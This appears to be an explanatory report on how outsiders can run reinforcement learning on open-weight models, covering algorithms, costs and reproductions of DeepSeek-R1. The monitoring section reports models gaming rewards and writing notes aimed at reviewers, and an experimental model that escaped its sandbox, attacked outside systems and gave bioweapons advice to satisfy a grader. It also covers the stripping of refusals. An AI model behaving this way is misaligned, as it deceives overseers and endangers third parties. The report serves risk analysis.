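# Capability gains from reinforcement learning by outsiders on open-weight models

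## Open weights and reinforcement learning by outsiders

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters, run the model privately and alter it. By contrast, people use ChatGPT and Claude through an app or a programming interface, while the parameters stay on servers that OpenAI and Anthropic control. Meta helped popularise open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight families too, but keep their most capable systems closed. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have become especially important suppliers of open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than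 a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks.

Publishing a model's parameters also lets other people continue training it. One way is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The original developer is the organisation that trained and released the model. An outside trainer is anyone else who continues the training, and downstream RL is RL that an outside trainer runs on a released model.

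Most reasons for further training are ordinary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, mentions adapting models to neglected languages and to specialised professional work. It also warns that malicious actors can train a released model for harmful purposes, and that its developer will have no way of knowing.

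### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. An algorithm processes an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

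Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the base model more usable. The developer collects examples of good responses from people or other models and trains the model to imitate them. However, the examples tend to put an upper limit on what the model learns.

In RL, a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying examples. The developer supplies tasks, any tools the model may use, and a way of scoring the result, which together make up an environment. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including every tool call. Some scores come from a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer. Others, called verifiable rewards, come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or running a suite of tests on a program.

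Developers group SFT and RL together as post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training as making the model an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's stated values. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests largely during post-training. Each training stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so anyone who has the weights can add another stage without repeating the earlier ones.

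### What a weights release contains

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the two differ. An open-source release should also give outsiders enough code and information to study and modify the system, though standards groups still argue over how much of the training process that must include. Most frontier releases stop well short of it. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a register of model openness that the Dutch Research Council supports, gives the following picture of one celebrated release:

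| Part | What DeepSeek provided for R1 |
|---|---|
| Weights of the base model and of R1 | Free download |
| Architecture | A fairly detailed description |
| Training techniques | A technical paper |
| Pretraining data | A stated size of 14.8 trillion tokens, no list of sources |
| Post-training data | A stated size of 1.5 million instances, no list of sources |
| Training code | None in the repository |

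The register has no category for RL environments or for the records a developer keeps while monitoring a run. Within about a week of R1's release, the model-sharing company Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing data and code (Neowin, *Hugging Face wants to make DeepSeek R1 fully open*).

These gaps limit some kinds of work more than others. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, points out that an organisation with only the weights cannot rebuild the model with a different data mixture, pretraining objective or architecture. It can still train the existing model further. For downstream RL, the weights are the only part an outside trainer cannot easily replace, because the trainer can create new tasks and scoring. But the trainer starts without knowing which test questions the model has already seen or what odd behaviour the original developer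 noticed and corrected.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1 on several benchmarks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical paper, explains how the company trained it. The paper first describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek produced by applying RL directly to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers skipped SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones.

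At each training step the model received 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic and made 16 attempts at each. A rule checked mathematical answers against the known ones, and test cases checked the programs. The model earned a further, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Neither reward assessed the content of the reasoning. The algorithm, GRPO, scored each attempt relative to the others on the same question. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts.

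In the paper's revised text, the model's average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Sampling several answers and keeping the most common one raised the score to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its own steps, although no one had shown it how.

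R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL when training R1. It began with SFT on a few thousand readable examples, then ran RL with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it selected the model's best outputs, mixed them with other material and ran SFT again, on about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of RL added scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from learned reward models. DeepSeek used these preference-based scores only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure encouraged reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

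DeepSeek was training its own model, so none of this was downstream RL. The work was important to outsiders because the base model, the finished models and a description of the method were all public, and because the central step needed questions with checkable answers rather than a large library of human reasoning. DeepSeek's result could not show whether others could repeat the work or how much that would cost.

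### Monitoring a run, and losing sight of it

RL monitoring means checking a training run for new capabilities and behaviours by examining its rewards, rollouts and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). A sudden rise in reward may reflect a new skill or a trick, and reading the rollouts helps to tell which. Evaluators can run the same tests on a checkpoint as on a finished model. Anthropic takes such checkpoints at various points in training, alongside a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

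Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems the company found in its own reinforcement learning. In February 2026 staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, and altered the environments. In April the company froze changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. During the freeze, its checks flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring.

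OpenAI's monitoring is more automated. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it uses RL with tools to train a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

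Despite its spending, Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training, and its human reviewers later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. To see what flawed environments can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), attacked other organisations' systems and gave bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader. The model had misbehaved less before this training. This was a company's own experiment with hand-picked bad environments, so it provides little evidence of how often such damage occurs. It does make it plausible that an outsider who trains a model on carelessly built tasks could produce one that behaves in ways nobody intended.

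The original developer would not find out about capability gains from an outsider's reinforcement learning (RL) run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a developer hosting a model can monitor its use, cut off an account, update safeguards or withdraw the model, but loses all of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. The loss of monitoring is even more complete for RL, because the rewards, rollouts and checkpoints are produced on machines the outside trainer owns or rents, and nothing sends them back to the developer.

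A developer also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model for which OpenAI has no equivalent remedy and which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote.

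A developer can imitate an outside trainer before releasing a model. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through further training, rather than by how it behaves as released. Few developers report doing so. Casper and colleagues found published tests of adversarial fine-tuning for only one of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, gpt-oss, though they note that developers may have run tests without reporting them.

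### Three kinds of change

Suppose an outside trainer runs RL on a downloaded model and the model's score on a test of hacking skill doubles. Any of three changes could produce that increase. The model may have learned to solve tasks that it previously failed however often it tried. It may have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally, or it may simply have stopped refusing.

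R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% is an average that could come from very different success rates on individual problems. A model with that score might solve 15.6% of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case more attempts would not help. Or it might have a 15.6% chance of solving each problem. With 16 independent attempts at each, it would then solve about 93% of them at least once, which is more than the trained R1-Zero solved in one try. Real models fall between these extremes. The closer a model is to the second, the more of its improvement under RL is a gain in reliability.

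Even then, the gain would still matter. A ten-step task succeeds about 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each step works 99% of the time. That improvement can make an agent reliable enough to use unattended.

Removing a model's refusals makes it answer more requests without adding to its knowledge. If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, removing them will therefore raise the model's score. Refusals are easy to remove. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, and Tse and colleagues add that training on harmless data can erode refusals by accident. When researchers filtered biological-threat material out of pretraining data, the resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject. Removing refusals from such a model makes it answer, but with little expertise,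 unless the user also supplies a textbook or scientific paper containing the information.

People often treat evidence of one of these changes as evidence of another. Showing that a few hundred training steps remove safeguards, or that training raises scores on single attempts, does not establish that outsiders can teach a model to do anything new and dangerous. To separate the three changes, a study needs to compare the trained model with a version that has lost its refusals but has had no training in the subject, and to give that version many attempts, good prompts and suitable tools. Researchers call this effort to bring out existing ability elicitation, and weak elicitation makes the training look more powerful than it was.

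How much capability does downstream RL add to a released model, beyond what a determined user could already get out of it? And who should watch these training runs for dangerous gains, when the original developer cannot see them?

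## How an outside training run works

An outside trainer starts by downloading a checkpoint, which may be a base model or one that the original developer has already post-trained. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, compared several candidates before training its coding model Composer 2. It tested their knowledge of programming, how well they kept track of a program's state, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, based on these tests.

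The trainer also has to decide how to present each question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on five sets of mathematics problems. The model averaged 38.2% when it received only the question and 0.0% when the question came inside the prompt DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. If training starts with DeepSeek's prompt, the score will rise steeply at first, but much of that rise will come from ability the model already had.

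The outside team next needs tasks and an automatic way to check the answers. Mathematics problems with known answers are the simplest case, but even they need preparation. For *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University collected 17,000 problems and had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. This avoided the need for software that compares formulas, which makes mistakes that would have rewarded wrong answers or penalised right ones.

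The run then repeats a cycle of attempts, scoring and weight updates, with each new round of attempts coming from the updated model. Diehl's *Training Small R1-like Reasoning Models* describes a small version that trains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on school arithmetic problems, using one GPU to generate attempts and three to update the weights. Each attempt can earn up to four points, two for the right answer and two for aspects of its format. Diehl reports that the model needs at least 50 steps just to get the format right.

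### Scoring a group of rollouts

DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the algorithm it used for R1-Zero, in an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, which trains an additional model to predict each attempt's reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO instead compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same question, so it doesn't need the additional model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this cuts the number of model copies in memory from three to two.

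The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two correct rollouts more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. The advantages add up to zero, so each correct rollout has a larger advantage when correct rollouts are rare.

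### Updating the weights

The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, which *DeepSeekMath* gives in slightly different notation:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_{t=1}^{\lvert o_i\rvert}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

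| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The weights under training |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over training questions and the rollouts sampled for them |
| $q$ | The question |
| $o_i$, $\lvert o_i\rvert$ | Rollout $i$ and its length in tokens |
| $o_{i,t}$, $o_{i,<t}$ | Token number $t$ of rollout $i$, and all the tokens before it |
| $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | The probabilities that the current model, and the model that generated the rollouts, assign to a token |
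| $\rho_{i,t}$ | The ratio of those two probabilities |
| $\varepsilon$ | The clipping range |
| $D_{i,t}$ | An estimate of how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy (KL divergence) |
| $\beta$ | The weight of the penalty for moving away |

Trainers need the ratio $\rho$ because they usually generate a large batch of rollouts and then make several updates from it. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches. By the last batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model generated the rollouts.

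Clipping limits how much any one batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common setting, a token in a successful rollout gets no further push once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value. In a failed rollout, the downward push stops at 0.8 times the old value. The upper limit leaves little room for unlikely tokens to grow, since a token with a probability of 1% can only reach 1.2% before the push stops. *DAPO* found that the model's answers were becoming nearly identical and raised the upper limit to 1.28 to keep more variety. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first RL stage for R1, which leaves very little clipping. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a low value discards the learning signal from many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

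The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the drift at each token as

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference copy assigns to the token. The estimate is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and the *DAPO* researchers dropped the penalty altogether. Liu and colleagues, who also drop it, explain why this is reasonable. A learned reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training examples, so the trainer has to keep the model close to such text. A rule that checks a numerical answer works equally well however much the model has changed. Dropping the penalty also removes the reference copy from memory.

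### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from any KL penalty, the group then has no effect on the weights, even though generating it used compute. If the trainer also rewards format, eight wrong answers can still earn different scores, and the model then learns formatting from them.

This makes the starting model's success rate very important. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The trainer then needs about 108 rollouts on average to get one group the model can learn from. At a success rate of 0.01%, the trainer needs about 10,000. Liu and colleagues point out that RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never reaches a correct answer. To see whether base models were ready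 for RL, they measured how often each one solved a mathematics problem at least once in eight attempts, and every model found some correct answers.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained three base models of about 8 billion parameters with the same algorithm and the same set of very hard mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B reached 84% in its best run, while Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B never got above 4%. Kazakov and Javat link the gap to pretraining, since Qwen3 was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens and the others on about 15 trillion, but the models also differ in architecture and data mixture.

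Trainers have several ways to waste fewer rollouts. *DAPO* discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step to its other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), however, this filter throws away most of the hard problems and concentrates training on those of middling difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of attempts with the problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps groups of 16 and gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard questions. Larger groups also help. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing a correct answer, while a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, has a 47% chance. None of these methods helps with a problem the model never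 solves. For that, the trainer needs easier versions of the task, partial credit, or supervised examples before RL begins.

### From single answers to agentic tasks

Each of R1-Zero's tasks called for one response. In an agentic task, the model takes an action, sees the result and then chooses the next one. Composer 2's training tasks took place in sandboxes that each held a codebase. The model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code or the web, and its reward depended largely on the state of the code at the end. A hard task could involve hundreds of tool calls.

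When the only reward comes at the end of a rollout, GRPO gives every token the same advantage. If an agent wastes 50 tool calls and then fixes the bug, training reinforces the wasted calls along with the fix. Over many rollouts this partly evens out, because wasted effort should be more common in the failures. *DeepSeekMath* found that using a learned model to score each reasoning step worked better than scoring only the result. DeepSeek still avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

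Long rollouts can also exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once. When Composer 2 nears this limit, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Cursor applied the final reward to the summaries as well, so training favoured summaries that kept the information needed later.

Agentic training also exposed two faults in the GRPO formula that Liu and colleagues had identified in work on mathematics. The first is that the formula divides by the rollout's length. If two failed rollouts have the same advantage of −0.58, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, each token in the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. The formula therefore penalises long failures less per token than short ones, while among correct answers it favours short ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain some of the growth in R1-Zero's response length that people had taken as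 a sign of improving reasoning.

The second fault is dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. This weighting becomes absurd once the reward includes minor matters such as style. Suppose eight rollouts all fix a bug, and seven score 1.00 while one scores 0.99 for an untidy comment. Because the standard deviation is tiny, the untidy rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it alone had failed to fix the bug.

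Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, which in the example above is about −0.009 for the untidy rollout and would be −0.875 for a real failure. Cursor adopted both changes for Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor dropped the standard deviation because of the second problem, where small differences in behaviour counted for far too much when every rollout in a group was equally correct.

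### Training a small part of the model

Updating every weight takes much more memory than running the model, because the training software must store extra numbers for each weight. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) cites an estimate of over 100 GB of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. Many outside trainers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

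$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Only $B$ and $A$ change during training, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$, is called the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. This makes RL possible on cheap hardware. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) used LoRA on a single 48 GB GPU that had too little memory for full training, though it also had to limit groups to eight rollouts.

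Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that a small adapter can hold what a model learns in RL because RL supplies little information. In supervised training, every token of an example carries information, but in RL a whole rollout provides only about one bit, which records whether it succeeded. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Consistent with this reasoning, LoRA matched full training on mathematics tasks in the company's experiments, even at rank 1, when the researchers chose a suitable learning rate (the size of each update). They also predict that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, since the information from its 5.3 million rollouts would fit in a small adapter.

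Later work supports the main finding but shows that LoRA can fail badly. When Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B with the same learning rate and schedule throughout, they got these scores on the hard mathematics problems:

| What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 76.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% |
| All weights | 77.3% |

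The differences among the successful runs mean little, because full training alone varied by several points between random seeds. The collapse at high rank is real, and larger batches did not prevent it. Thinking Machines Lab, which tuned the learning rate for each setting, saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, so Kazakov and Javat blame the combination of training settings rather than the rank alone. They also found that LoRA scored 11.8% on logic puzzles against 19.1% for full training, but they ran each only once. Two kinds of adapter more elaborate than LoRA did about as well as full training on the mathematics problems.

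For mathematics on small models, an adapter is usually enough. The evidence for agentic work is much thinner. An adapter should still have enough capacity, since a long rollout also ends in one score and so carries little information, but Cursor did not test this because it updated every weight in its model. Cursor also pretrained the model further on code before RL, and Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when the training data contains more information than the adapter can hold. An outside trainer who wants to add a lot of new knowledge, rather than practise existing skills, will probably need to train all the weights.

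LoRA reduces memory use more than computation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab results, says LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full training. The full-size model still has to generate every rollout.

### What is free and what is scarce

The training software is free. *DAPO* built its system on the open library verl and published its code and data. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* also used verl. Diehl used the ready-made GRPO trainer in TRL, which Hugging Face maintains, and Liu and colleagues used the library Oat. According to kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA*, the library prime-rl supports LoRA for both supervised training and RL. Anyone who can run a Python program and rent a few GPUs can therefore train a small model on mathematics problems.

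Agentic training needs things that no library includes, most obviously environments. Cursor ran a private copy of the service behind its editor so that the model trained with the same tools customers use. Each rollout had its own virtual machine with a full development setup, and each of Cursor's clusters could start more than 500 of these machines per second. Cursor routed the machines' internet traffic through a filter to limit effects on the outside world.

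Good graders are also hard to build. A test suite can show that code works, but Cursor also wanted code that was concise and followed good practice, so it added rewards for style and communication and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. It also had to keep watching the run for unwanted behaviour. At one point the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and it also tended to stop using any tool but the terminal. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits, which a less experienced or less patient trainer might have missed.

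Rollouts take a lot of computing power. *DAPO* sampled 8,192 responses of up to 20,480 tokens in each round, or as many as 168 million tokens, to train a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Rollouts also vary in length, so a system that waits for all of them leaves most of its machines idle while the slowest finish. Cursor ran generation and training separately, and loaded new weights into the generating machines even in the middle of a rollout. It hired Fireworks AI to generate the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe.

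Very large models create additional engineering problems. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, because a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network called experts. Tiny numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can send a token to different experts. The ratio $\rho$ then compares the outputs of two different computations, which makes the update noisy. Cursor solved this by recording the router's choices during generation and reusing most of them in training. The rounding method also mattered, and training broke down after about a hundred steps when Cursor used a faster, approximate form of division in one low-precision number format.

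## What the cheap reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 showed

Other groups began repeating DeepSeek's training within days of R1's release, some at very low prices. For comparison, *DeepSeek-R1* reports about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for R1-Zero and about 80 hours on the same number for R1. Preparing the supervised fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, for a total of roughly 147,000. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature* put the cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

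At $2 per GPU-hour, the GPU-hours account for the full $294,000. That leaves no money for the experiments DeepSeek first ran on a 30-billion-parameter model, so the total seems to cover the successful runs but not the work of learning how to do them.

### Reinforcement learning on base models

The cheapest reproduction was *TinyZero*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley. They trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-3B on multiplication and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Their instructions call for two GPUs and the free library verl, and they say anyone can repeat the experiment for less than $30.

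Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* reports that the model's first outputs were useless, but that it learned to propose an answer, check it and revise it until it worked. It also learned to split multiplication problems into easier parts. A version with 0.5 billion parameters made one guess and stopped, while versions with 1.5 billion or more learned ways to search. Pan and colleagues don't give scores from before and after training, so it is hard to say how much the model improved.

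Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, worked on a much larger scale in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with up to 32 billion parameters, using PPO rather than GRPO, with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They collected about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, leaving out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their checker could not score them reliably. They trained the 32B model for 1,100 steps on the full set, then for 100 more on about 13,000 problems it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

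DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to the same 32B base model, which allows a direct comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's version scored 47.0%. Open-Reasoner-Zero also scored about half a point higher on both MATH-500 (competition math problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). These differences are too small to show which model is better, but the similar scores show that another team could match DeepSeek's result without its code or data.

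Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but a step can include any number of rollouts. Each of theirs used 8,192, so their 1,200 steps come to about 9.8 million rollouts, nearly twice the 5.3 million that DeepSeek used for the full-size R1-Zero. Without the batch size of DeepSeek's 32B run, we can infer little from the number of steps about which team used less compute.

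The amount of data also mattered. When the team trained on only the 7,500 problems in a standard academic set, the score soon levelled off, but it kept rising with larger sets.

Hu and colleagues do not give AIME scores for the untrained models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested recent reasoning models and found that the 7B base model scored 3.3% on AIME 2024 and the trained version scored 19.7%.

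### Starting from a model that already reasons

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1's outputs, a form of SFT called distillation. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with RL on about 40,000 competition problems. They report that the resulting model, DeepScaleR, scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.8% before RL and 40.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The run took 3,800 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs and cost $4,500.

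Luo and colleagues estimate that copying DeepSeek's procedure directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100 hours even for this small model. At the same hourly price, that would be about $83,000. They saved money by starting with a distilled model and keeping responses short early in training. According to the model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, they used 8 GPUs for the first stage and 32 for the later stages, when they raised the length limit to 16,000 tokens and then 24,000.

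DeepScaleR gained more from distillation than from RL. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models on AIME 2024, Alibaba's original 1.5B mathematics model scored 11.3%, DeepSeek's distilled version scored 28.7%, and DeepScaleR, which was made by applying RL to the distilled version, scored 37.0%. Distillation from R1 had therefore added about 17 percentage points and RL about 8.

Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to rebuild the data and code missing from DeepSeek's release, offers more evidence for imitating a stronger model than for RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested an Open-R1 model that had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning. It scored 48.3% on AIME 2024, while the RL-trained 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 19.7%. The comparison is rough, because the supervised projects generally started from models that Alibaba had already taught to follow instructions.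 Still, several supervised models of this size beat the RL ones. An outsider who wants a small reasoning model may do better by training it on a strong model's work, if one is available, than by using RL with an answer checker. Open-R1 also published a set of mathematics problems, some of which Hu and colleagues used for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

The company Prime Intellect wanted to show that RL does not need one large cluster. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which outside contributors generated rollouts on their own machines while a central cluster updated the weights. Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so the contributors' machines could do most of the computation. Each new set of weights was 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the contributors, who therefore worked with weights at least two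 steps old. In tests on a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did not slow learning.

Since anyone could join, a contributor might have cheated by running a smaller model. To detect this, Prime Intellect required each contributor to submit a compressed record of the model's internal activity. Its machines could check this record up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated the text, and the system expelled contributors who failed the check.

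The distributed training system worked, but the training improved the model only slightly. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained it on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks over two weeks of runs. The model's score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on AIME 2024, from 64.8% to 64.9% on AIME 2025 and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test. The model did not learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was the other goal of the training.

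Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive RL that Alibaba had already given QwQ. They also found QwQ less stable in training than a distilled model built on the same base, and suspect that QwQ's earlier RL caused this. If they are right, outsiders will find it harder to improve a reasoning model that has already had extensive RL than a base model.

### What the prices include

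The table compares these projects with DeepSeek's own training. The retested scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues, and a dash means there is no comparable score.

| Project | Starting model | Method and tasks | Compute or cost | AIME 2024 as reported | AIME 2024 retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B base | RL on Countdown and multiplication | Under $30 | – | – |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B base | PPO on mathematics and reasoning | Cost not stated | 17.9% after | 3.3% to 19.7% |
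| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | PPO on mathematics and reasoning | 1,200 steps, cost not stated | 48.1% after | – |
| DeepScaleR | Distilled R1, 1.5B | GRPO on mathematics | 3,800 A100 hours, $4,500 | 28.8% to 43.1% | 28.7% to 37.0% |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7B | SFT on written reasoning, no RL | Cost not stated | – | 48.3% after |
| INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | Modified GRPO on mathematics and programming | Two weeks, cost not stated | 76.6% to 78.8% | – |
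| DeepSeek R1-Zero and R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | GRPO and SFT on a wide range of tasks | 147,000 H800 hours, $294,000 | 15.6% to 77.9% (R1-Zero) | – |

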